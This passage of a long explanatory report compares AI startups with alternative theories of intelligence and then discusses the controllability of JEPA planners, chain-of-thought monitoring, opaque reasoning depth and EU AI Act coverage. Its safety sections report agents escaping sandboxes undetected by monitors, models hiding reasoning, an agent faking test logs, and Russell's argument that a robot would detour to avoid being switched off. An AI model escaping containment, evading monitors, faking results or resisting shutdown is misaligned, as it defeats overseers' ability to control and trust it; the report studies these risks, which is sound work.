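AMI Labs' claim is the hardest to test. Researchers could train a JEPA, a video generator and a robot model built on a language model on the same recordings, with the same compute, at each of several scales, then test all three on unfamiliar physical tasks. To prove LeCun right, the results would have to show the language-based model's success rate leveling off with scale while the JEPA's kept rising, not just the language-based model failing at one scale.

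## What happened to earlier startups with alternative theories of intelligence

Nobody has run those comparisons yet, so the record of earlier startups is some of the best evidence about bets like AMI Labs'. The best-known examples, Numenta and Vicarious, tried to build general intelligence from a theory of the brain. Each got good results on narrow problems, but neither came close to its goal. The two companies tested much the same idea, so their record is weaker evidence against new theories of intelligence than it first seems.

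### Numenta and the single procedure

Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, then a doctoral student at Stanford. In his book *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins pointed out that the parts of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) that handle vision, hearing and touch look much alike. He concluded that they all run the same procedure, which stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next.

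Numenta's version of this procedure, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), represents each input by activating a small share of its artificial cells. In a typical set-up, the cells form 2,048 columns, and each input activates 40 columns. Two unrelated inputs share fewer than one active column on average, so noise rarely makes the system confuse them. Each column has several cells, and which of them fires depends on the preceding inputs, so the system represents the C in "ABCD" differently from the C in "XBCY". When a cell fires, it strengthens its links from the cells that fired just before it. The next time those earlier cells fire, the system predicts that this one will fire next.

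HTM learns continuously, one input at a time, which suits it to spotting anomalies in a stream of data such as a server's workload:

anomaly score = 1 − (active columns the system predicted / all active columns).

HTM's anomaly score is the share of active columns it failed to predict, so if it predicted 30 of 40, the score is 0.25. On a public benchmark that Numenta released in 2015, HTM scored about 70 out of 100, better than most rivals and about the same as the best. But Numenta had designed the benchmark, and detecting unusual readings is a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

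Numenta set out to replace deep learning but later sold ways to run it more cheaply. It started from one of its ideas about the brain, that only a few neurons are active at once, and set most of a transformer's parameters to zero so that a chip could skip those multiplications. If 90% of the parameters are zero, only a tenth of the multiplications remain, but the actual saving is smaller because chips handle scattered zeros inefficiently.

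Hawkins revised the theory in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In the new version, each of the neocortex's many thousands of columns learns its own models of whole objects by linking what it senses to a location on the object. The columns then vote on what the object is. If one fingertip feels a handle, the object could be a cup or a jug, but a second fingertip on the rim may show which it is. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first software to implement the theory.

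In January 2025, Numenta turned the project into a separate nonprofit. The nonprofit had a director, Viviane Clay, and seven other full-time employees, according to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor*. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) lists its goals for 2026 as expanding its community, building a platform and adding capabilities. Monty's main published tests involve recognising 77 household objects. Hawkins's theory is still at the stage of small experiments more than 20 years after Numenta was founded.

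### Vicarious and the Recursive Cortical Network

George left Numenta in 2010 to found Vicarious with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. In October 2013 the company announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites used to keep out automated programs. Luis von Ahn, who had helped invent CAPTCHAs, was unimpressed and said he saw such claims every few months. Vicarious had not published its research, and critics wanted a peer-reviewed paper before accepting the claim, according to Live Science.

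The paper came out in *Science* four years later. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* introduced the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), a vision system with several assumptions about objects built in. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, explain how these work:

- RCN represents an object's outline separately from its surface, so it can recognise a letter "A" whatever its colour or texture.
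- It builds outlines from smaller parts that can each shift a little. Links between neighbouring parts make them shift together, so a letter can bend without breaking up.
- Information flows down as well as up. Part of a word may look like an "m" in isolation, but if "un" explains the whole image better, the system drops the "m".

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that a single RCN model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs and between 57% and 64% of those from three other providers. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if software can solve 1% of them. In a separate test of reading text in photographs, RCN outperformed deep neural networks with 300 times less training data. It could also still read CAPTCHAs when their letters were spaced further apart, a change that sharply reduced a convolutional network's accuracy.

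The results were real, but letters suit a system that looks for outlines. George and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that assumes more learns faster but can solve fewer problems. They hoped to find assumptions in the brain specific enough to help but general enough to apply widely.

They also predicted that unified models like RCN would probably win in the long run, and compared each deep-learning network to an organism confined to its own niche. But a single language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, so the method they considered narrow turned out to be the broader one. Their complaint that deep learning needs far more practice than people do has proved much more accurate.

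### Planning with rules

Vicarious also tried to build a system that could plan. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested one on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Software describes each frame as a list of objects with yes-or-no attributes, such as colour and position. The system then learns rules, called schemas, about what causes what. For example, a ball touching a brick of a certain colour might bring a reward. Several rules can predict the same result:

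result = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)(1 − S₃)…,

where each S is 1 if all of that rule's conditions hold and 0 if any of them fails. The result therefore occurs if at least one rule applies. To plan, the system picks a reward and works backwards through the rules to find actions that would lead to it.

Kansky and colleagues trained the system on a small version of Breakout and tested it on variations it had never played. They compared it with A3C, a leading deep reinforcement learning method of the time, which had trained on the standard game.

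| Change to the game | A3C, also given object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The comparison favored A3C by averaging only the best two of its five training runs. But the Schema Network was given the objects in the game, so it did not have to solve the hard problem of finding them in an image. The game also had no randomness. The learning method could not handle a situation that led to different outcomes at different times, so the researchers removed such contradictions from the data. They planned to extend the system to continuous and unpredictable environments, like those in which robots have to work.

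Vicarious correctly identified a weakness in deep learning, but its solution worked only in very orderly environments. The weakness persists. In 2026, changing the background colour was enough to make planning fail in LeWorldModel, the small JEPA.

### Warehouse robots and a sale

Vicarious increasingly concentrated on robots. It published a roadmap that began with industrial applications and led through general-purpose robots to human-level AI. In February 2020 it raised $50 million as a "robotics-focused" startup, according to Vicarious' *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty* (2020). According to Intrinsic, Vicarious' service included robots for kitting (gathering items that belong together) and for stacking goods on pallets.

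Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, bought Vicarious's robotics business in 2022, while George and a smaller team joined DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. The deal separated the robots from the research they were supposed to lead to. The American Bazaar reports that Vicarious had raised roughly $250 million. Alphabet didn't disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell whether investors recovered that money.

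In February 2026, George left Google DeepMind to lead research on brain-inspired general intelligence at Astera, a nonprofit that has committed more than $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). That is about four times what Vicarious raised in total.

### Geometric Intelligence and Nnaisense

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a prominent critic of deep learning, founded Geometric Intelligence with Zoubin Ghahramani of the University of Cambridge. Metz's *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company* (2016) says the startup promised to surpass Google's and Facebook's deep-learning systems but would not explain how. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Creates AI Lab, Buying Startup Geometric Intelligence* (2016) reports that the startup was working on methods from cognitive science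 that need less data.

Uber bought the company in December 2016, when it was two years old and had 15 staff. It had reportedly published no research and sold no product (Marinova, 2016, *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of*). Marcus stepped down as head of Uber's new AI laboratory four months after its creation. Uber closed the laboratory in May 2020, during the pandemic, along with other projects outside its main business (Abril, 2020, *Uber's new plan*). The case is almost useless as evidence about the startup's ideas, because outsiders never got to test them and Uber had financial reasons for closing the laboratory.

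Nnaisense, which Schmidhuber co-founded in Lugano in 2014, had the "ultimate goal of marketing general-purpose AIs", according to the startup database Motherbase. In practice it built custom systems for industry. Its fields included steel and glass production, and it worked with an Audi subsidiary on automated parking, according to startup.ch. It also won a 2017 competition to teach a simulated body to run.

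The German asset manager ACATIS bought Nnaisense in October 2025 and now has exclusive rights to its model for predicting financial markets (ACATIS, 2025). But Nnaisense had always used neural networks. Its sale shows how hard it is for a small company to pay for general AI research, whatever its theory of intelligence.

### Is there a pattern?

An investor could see the same pattern in these cases. A startup with a new theory of intelligence gets a striking result on a narrow task, fails to extend it to broader ones, turns to whatever customers will pay for, and ends up as part of a larger company or as a nonprofit.

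Only Vicarious closely fits every part of this pattern. Numenta fits most of it, although the company kept operating after its nonprofit spin-off was created. Geometric Intelligence never published a result, and Nnaisense didn't reject deep learning. Vicarious and Numenta are closer to one long test of a single theory than to two separate failures, because George helped found both companies and both relied on Hawkins's argument that the neocortex uses one procedure throughout.

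Turning to applications or being sold is also weak evidence that a startup has failed. DeepMind was founded in 2010, the same year as Vicarious, when few researchers took general intelligence seriously as a goal. Its best-known early result was on Atari games, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its bet on ever larger language models was also a minority view at first. Both later became leaders in the field.

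Whether to count them makes a large difference. A simple rule for estimating a success rate from a few cases, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

chance that the next one succeeds = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2).

With no successes among the four startups above, the estimated chance of success is 1/6, or 17%. Adding DeepMind and OpenAI as successes raises it to 3/8, or 38%. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the cases are few and people remember successes more easily than failures. The result also depends largely on which companies are included.

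DeepMind and OpenAI used neural networks, which kept improving as computing power grew, while Vicarious and Numenta relied on structure they built in by hand. The outcome is what one would expect from the bitter lesson. RCN also faced a technical obstacle. George and colleagues concede that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find even approximately correct answers in a network of its kind.

### Ideas that return

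An idea can fail because the hardware isn't ready. LeCun's convolutional networks read cheques for banks in the 1990s, but most computer vision researchers preferred other methods until 2012. By then, graphics chips could train much larger networks, and Li's ImageNet collection provided enough labelled photos to train them on. Neural networks now dominate AI, though their commercial record in 2005 gave little sign that they would.

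Any failed idea could be defended this way, so the defence needs some evidence that more computing power would help. Vicarious published code for RCN in 2017, and chips have become far faster since, yet RCN has not become a serious competitor to deep learning. Hawkins's newer theory has had less time and much less money, so its small results are weak evidence of what it could do with more of both.

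### What has changed

Today's dissenters have far more money. AMI Labs' first round alone was about four times Vicarious's total funding. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes a group of researchers who think language models lack something that evolution gave people. More money lets a company run larger experiments, but also lets it go longer without showing that its idea works.

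Liquid AI, Inception and Sakana AI also have working products that use the methods they promote. Vicarious had paying customers too, but stacking pallets was weak evidence for a theory of general intelligence. All five of today's best-known startups use deep learning, so they can run their models on the same chips as everyone else and adopt improvements from larger laboratories. This was much harder for a company whose system passed messages around a hand-designed graph.

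The newer startups still resemble the earlier ones in some ways. LeCun's comparison of a machine with a teenager learning to drive is close to Vicarious's argument about data efficiency. World Labs also turned to robots, buying SceniX shortly before it sold itself to AMD. Jeff Bezos and Samsung invested in both Vicarious and AMI Labs.

AMI Labs resembles Vicarious more than the other four startups do. It has a famous scientist, a theory of what current AI lacks, and no product yet. The main reason to expect a different outcome is that JEPAs learn most of their structure from data, and in Meta's experiments with robot video, they improved predictably with more computing power. Vicarious never published a comparable result for RCN.

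## Would these systems be easier or harder to keep under control?

AMI Labs is trying to build machines that plan their own actions in the physical world. LeCun expects such machines to be safer than language models because engineers can build limits into the planner. That is an advantage for a robot with a narrow job, but it is unproven for a very capable planner, because the limits are only as good as the machine's predictions and the objectives its designers choose. Overseers would also lose the written reasoning they can now read in language models, although that safeguard is already weakening.

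### Guardrails inside the planner

A language model learns to decline dangerous requests during training, so its caution is a habit that an unusual request may fail to trigger. In his 2023 slides, LeCun proposed "objective-driven" systems, which would check each plan against built-in limits before acting. One way to write this is to add a constraint to the planning problem from his 2022 paper:

minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₘ)

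subject to Gⱼ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail j and every step t.

C is again the cost of a predicted state, and each guardrail cost G rises above zero when a state is unacceptable.

Suppose a robot has to carry a hot kettle past a child, and one guardrail requires it to stay at least a metre away, so G = 1 − distance.

| Route | Time | Predicted closest distance | G | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
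| Direct | 5 seconds | 0.4 m | 0.6 | No |
| Around the table | 7 seconds | 1.1 m | −0.1 | Yes |
| Through the hall | 10 seconds | 2.0 m | −1.0 | Yes |

The robot goes around the table however urgent the task is, because no amount of time saved would allow it to break a guardrail. If the designers had instead added a penalty to the travel time, the robot would take the direct route whenever the penalty was below about 3.3 seconds per metre.

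But the check applies only to predictions. If the world model places the child 20 centimetres too far away, the robot will come within 0.9 metres of the child and register no violation. Because the robot picks the fastest route that passes the check, it will often end up near the limit, where small errors matter most. The designers also need a fallback for when no plan passes the check, and standing still with a kettle may not be safe if the child is running towards the robot.

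If the world model is a JEPA, it may leave out things that are hard to predict, such as a child's next step, and a guardrail can't protect anything the model leaves out.

### What a capable planner does with a mistake

The cost module in LeCun's 2022 paper has a fixed part called the intrinsic cost. Examples include hunger (low energy reserves), pain, curiosity and pleasure in human company. LeCun wanted this part to be immutable so that the machine's behaviour could not drift. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun's paper gives no detailed reason to expect such costs to make a machine controllable or kind. An immutable cost also preserves any mistake its designers made.

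Some of the proposed cost terms would make a system harder to control. A robot that is designed to avoid a low battery, and predicts that people may not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals make the same things useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch the coffee.

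Russell's argument does not depend on the robot having a survival instinct. Suppose the robot is assigned a penalty of 100 for failing to deliver the coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone on the direct route will switch it off. The expected penalty for that route is 5, so if a detour around the person carries a penalty of 2, the robot will take the detour. A guardrail against touching the off switch would not prevent this, because the robot never goes near the switch. Today's JEPA planners plan only a few movements ahead and could not reason this way, so the argument applies to the machines LeCun hopes to build.

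Kindness is harder to specify than distance. Byrnes sketches one way to do it, in which people watch a robot's video and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans feel joy or are praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze it inside the cost module. The robot could then score well by keeping people on a permanent heroin drip, since they would be joyful and grateful. It might also discover that certain visual textures produce high scores, and make films with those textures for itself to watch.

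A planner is likely to find errors like these because it searches for the plans that score best. As with Sakana's kernel searches, the more options it tries, the more likely it is to find one that passes a faulty check, so the same guardrail becomes less safe as planning improves.

A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the design, including a separate controller for altruism. It concedes that the result would not be provably safe but notes that the training methods used on language models aren't either. That comparison is fair, but language models have one advantage in it because they learn from human writing and so start with a detailed picture of what people approve of. A model trained on video has to get that picture elsewhere, quite possibly from a language model.

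### LeCun's replies

LeCun has long argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that engineers can add safeguards as problems appear. In October 2026, he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for a superhuman machine to appear suddenly. He added that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

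LeCun had been blunter in an interview described in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The headline combines two separate remarks. LeCun said that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including the July attack on the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

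This explanation supports his critics more than he seems to think. A sandbox is a guardrail, and agents that use a gap in it to pursue an assigned task are doing what Byrnes expects of a capable planner. LeCun is probably right that better security would have prevented these incidents. But designers would have to find the gaps before the machine does, which gets harder as machines get better at finding them.

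The comparison with jets has a similar weakness. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and manufacturers could fix the fault. The same approach works for kettle-carrying robots, but it would fail if a single accident were too large to recover from. LeCun denies that such accidents are plausible. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, disagrees. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten human survival within ten years. Their disagreement is largely about whether such goals would arise without anyone intending them. Russell's argument gives a reason to think they could, but doesn't show how likely that is.

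### Chain-of-thought monitoring is weakening

Developers of language models currently rely heavily on monitoring the chain of thought. A second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and flags anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this can reveal bad intentions that don't show in the final answer. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the outcome, so it puts little pressure on a model to keep those intentions out of its reasoning.

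The arrangement is fragile. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes how a developer may find a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Scoring the reasoning steps might improve safety in other ways, but it could also teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring depends on were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some were weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve,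 without writing any steps, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

Another of AISI's tests is especially relevant to systems that don't reason in words, because developers can only monitor a system's actions when nobody can read its reasoning. Models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. The monitor missed many escapes from the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, escaped that sandbox undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs,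 so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

The alternatives may be hard to read, but language models are becoming hard to read too, and scaling itself seems to be part of the cause. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training.

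### How much reasoning can stay unwritten

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a way to compare designs before anyone trains them. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of simple operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can perform without producing something a person can read. A transformer's depth is limited because it has to pass long reasoning through its written tokens, but other designs may be able to carry out long reasoning without writing it down.

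The table applies their formulas, without the constant factors, to a model with L = 50 layers, T = 100,000 tokens, D = 4,096 numbers per representation and K = 10,000 steps of reasoning.

| Design | Opaque depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) | 1,400 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.2 million |
| Transformer that reasons in numbers instead of words | K × L × (log T + log D) | 14 million |
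| Text diffusion with readable drafts | The depth of one pass | 1,400 |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | No fixed limit | – |

Most of the increase in the second row doesn't apply to Mamba and similar state-space models, even though they are recurrent. Their memory updates are linear in the old memory, so software can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 17 rounds for 100,000 updates. The original liquid networks can't use this shortcut because each neuron's state affects how fast that state changes. Liquid AI's current models don't use the original networks' equations and should be about as readable as a transformer of similar depth.

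A fixed-size memory is more worrying if a company saves it between conversations. Today's assistants mostly keep notes in text, which an investigator can read. A saved block of numbers could hold the result of any amount of earlier reasoning.

Depth measures only how many unwritten steps a design allows. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of this measure had grown slowly in open-weight models over recent years. AISI's figure rose much faster, from six minutes to 40. Unless GPT-6 Astra has a very different design from the open models, it must be making more use of the unwritten steps that transformers have always had.

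### Reading drafts, memories and predictions

Diffusion language models have had the most detailed test of the three alternatives. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's diffusion model, which rewrites a block of text over as many as 48 passes. Between passes, it carries forward a draft and lists of numbers that can represent several possible words at once. The model's opaque depth is up to 28.6 times that of the autoregressive Gemma model it came from if people can't read those numbers, but the ratio is 1.1 if they can.

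To find out which figure applies, the researchers restricted what the numbers could carry, keeping only the words to which the model gave a probability above 3% at each position. The model's scores on mathematics, science and programming tests did not fall. Even on the first pass, more than 85% of the words kept were recognisable guesses at the final text or closely related to it. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma, although this may partly be because long answers span several blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order.

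Some of the model's reasoning still disappeared from the finished text. When the researchers asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before the explanation, the model first wrote 9, apparently because it counted 400. It then filled in the explanation and changed the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers and only then replaced it. An overseer would need the saved drafts to follow that calculation.

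Engels and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which made the model. They warn that heavy reinforcement learning or a different design could make later models much more opaque. Their result may not hold for Inception's Mercury models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

Refusal training doesn't automatically carry over to diffusion models. An autoregressive model that begins an answer by declining tends to continue that way, so training can work largely by shaping the opening words. A diffusion model may settle the middle of an answer first, so developers need to train and test refusals on text at every stage of completion. The ability to revise could help, because a model that detects a harmful draft can still replace it, but words settled early are sometimes hard to correct.

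The evidence for Mamba-type models is thinner but encouraging. Engels and colleagues cite work by Liang and Pan, who used activation patching, a standard method for studying transformers. It copies internal numbers from one run into another to see which of them change the output. Liang and Pan identified the parts of a Mamba model that determine which of two people a sentence refers to. This is one small grammatical skill, and identifying the parts behind it is much simpler than detecting a plan.

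Unlike a language model, a JEPA planner produces an explicit list of predicted states and their scores, which engineers could record and inspect before the robot moves. But the list consists of numbers, and a decoder that turns them into pictures can get details wrong, as happened with LeWorldModel, or draw something plausible that the planner never represented. Klindt and colleagues' results suggest that positions and speeds should be easy to read out under ideal conditions but much harder for an arm pursuing goals, which is when oversight matters most.

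Orchestration may be the easiest of the alternatives to follow, provided the models communicate in words. Sakana's Fugu Ultra writes out which model should do what, so an investigator can read the plan. Orchestration would be harder to follow if the models exchanged internal numbers instead, a possibility Redwood Research worries about in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026).

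### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs its model in a data centre can watch for misuse, close an account or replace a faulty version. Liquid AI gives up most of that control when it publishes weights for people to run on their own devices. It can't see the requests or take the copies back. Users can also fine-tune a copy, which may remove its refusals.

LFM3-1.7B fails most hard command-line tasks, so the danger from such models is limited for now. Much larger open models are closer to the frontier. AISI found that two leading ones perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Whatever Liquid AI does, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may therefore be available without any monitoring about half a year later. Small models will add to the problem once they acquire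 such abilities, because they can run on cheap devices.

Self-improvement on modest computing power, as Sakana proposes, would weaken another safeguard. Governments can influence advanced AI partly because it needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. A training run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days is hard to hide. If better methods cut the computation a hundredfold, 100 chips could do the same work in the same time, and they would fit in one room. Many more groups could then experiment with agents that rewrite themselves, and one such agent, from Sakana's Darwin Gödel Machine, has faked its test logs.

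The evidence that this will happen is weak. The largest known efficiency gains have depended on scale, and laboratories with more chips benefit from better methods too. Chip controls would probably still slow the development of the strongest systems, but they would do less to stop others from reaching today's level.

### The case for lower risk

Smaller and more specialised systems could still make AI safer overall. A model that predicts wear in an aircraft engine can't write malware or persuade people. A JEPA that only predicts, with no planner attached, doesn't choose actions to minimise an objective, so it can't exploit gaps in one. If customers can do their work with such systems, they have less need for a general agent with access to their email and bank accounts.

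A robot can also test its world model by predicting what will happen, acting, and measuring its error moments later. There is no comparable check on whether a language model has good intentions. But everyday success is weak evidence about rare events. If a guardrail holds in 3,000 varied trials, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that makes 2,000 plans a day could still break the guardrail twice a day.

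This argument also applies better to systems for AMI Labs' likely first customers than to the company's goal. LeCun wants machines that can learn almost any task quickly, and such machines would no longer be narrow tools.

### Tests that would decide

Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly publish their language models' opaque depth and let outsiders check it. In its stress tests, a model works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, first simply because it is instructed to and then after training to avoid detection. Running the same tests on autoregressive, diffusion and hybrid models of equal ability would show which designs make hidden plans easier to catch. The proposal covers only models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. It would therefore miss most of what Liquid AI and Inception make, even though startups often try new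 designs first.

For JEPAs, researchers could show overseers a decoded plan and ask them to predict what the robot will do and whom it might hurt. These tests should include cases in which the world model is wrong.

Settling the dispute between LeCun and Byrnes requires an experiment in simulation, where researchers know the true state of the world. They would fix the guardrails, let the planner examine 100 plans, then 10,000, then a million, and count real violations at each stage. The simulation should also include a person who sometimes switches the robot off. If violations or detours around that person become more common as the planner examines more plans, Byrnes and Russell are right about the design. LeCun's claim would gain its first solid support if both stayed rare, not only with simple guardrails such as distance but also with ones a network had to learn.

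## Do safety rules written for large language models cover these labs?

No AI law in force in December 2026 would require AMI Labs to run such an experiment. The main laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them, what they produce and how much their developers earn. By these tests, the EU's basic duties apply to Liquid AI and almost certainly to Inception. Stricter duties in Europe, California and New York are aimed at the largest models, and none of the five labs is known to have trained one. A JEPA that produces neither language nor pictures might fall outside the EU's model rules, whatever its size.

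### Europe's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. The definition is not limited to language, and it expressly includes models that learn by "self-supervision at scale", as both language models and JEPAs do.

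Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft had proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* says 10²³ is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that means training on about 17 trillion tokens.

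A model can be too narrow to count even if it is above this threshold, or general enough to count even if it is below. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives weather modelling as an example of too narrow a task, but notes that the Commission left "significant generality" undefined. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

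The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including adversarial testing, incident reporting and protection against theft. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes this risk when total training compute is "greater than 10^25" operations.

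The Commission can also designate a model below that line. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include parameters, data, compute and "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The last of these is close to LeCun's definition of intelligence. But the Commission can designate only models that already count as general-purpose. The standard is also high, because Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* counts capabilities as high-impact only if they are at least as strong as those of the leading models.

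The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### The five labs under European law

By the six-operations rule, LFM3-1.7B's pre-training took about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, which passes the first threshold. Fine-tuning adds about 8%, which leaves the model roughly 40 times below the second. By the same rule, LFM2-1.2B took about 7 × 10²² operations and fell short of the first threshold. Its successor, LFM2.5, has the same architecture, but Liquid AI trained it on almost three times as much text. That took about 2 × 10²³ operations, enough to make the model "general-purpose".

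Developers of open models can skip some of the paperwork, but only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the developer doesn't charge for the model. Liquid AI's licence for LFM2 excluded commercial use by companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue. If LFM3 has a similar licence, it probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. Liquid AI derived all six LFM3 models from one base model, so the base model's compute counts toward each one's total.

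Inception discloses neither Mercury 3's parameter count nor the number of tokens used to train it. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, training it on about 17 trillion tokens would take 10²⁵ operations. If it uses ten billion, reaching that total would take ten times as many tokens. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. Inception has raised $50 million, so the cost would not rule this out. However, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, diffusion takes between three and 18 times as much compute as autoregression to reach the same prediction error. A diffusion model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations may therefore be no more capable than an autoregressive model trained with far fewer.

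World Labs' Atlas has 14 billion parameters, so it would need about 120 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations but only about 1.2 trillion to pass 10²³. For images and video, however, the Commission's test covers only generation from text, so a version of Atlas that accepted only pictures and camera positions would not meet it, even if it produced the same video.

AMI Labs has a simpler defence for now, because it has no product. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. AMI could lose this exclusion without a public launch, because supplying a model free of charge in the course of business counts as placing it on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields. If Nabla used AMI's world model in a product for doctors, the exclusion would probably end.

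A JEPA planner produces representations and robot movements, so it would also fail the Commission's simple test, however much compute it used. Meta's largest RoboJEPA predictor took 9.5 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold, not counting the training of its frozen encoder. The Commission could still apply the broader definition in Article 3(63), and should if one model can clear tables, drive and handle laboratory equipment. A JEPA that only predicts wear in aircraft engines looks more like a narrow system such as a weather model. If the Commission decided that a planner was too narrow, it also could not designate it as a systemic risk.

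### Compute that nobody adds up

Sakana's Fugu is difficult for a different reason. It passes work to models that other companies trained, and its coordinator is built on an existing model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to Freshfields, when the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A coordinator with eight billion parameters would need almost 700 billion tokens of further training to reach the lower threshold, and learning to choose between models probably takes far less.

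The companies that trained the models in Fugu's pool still have their own duties, but they don't have to test what the models can do together. This leaves a gap, because Fugu Ultra outperforms every model in its pool on some tests. A regulator could argue that Sakana is responsible for Fugu because it sells Fugu under its own name and calls it a model. The question is still open in practice because Sakana does not yet offer Fugu in the EU.

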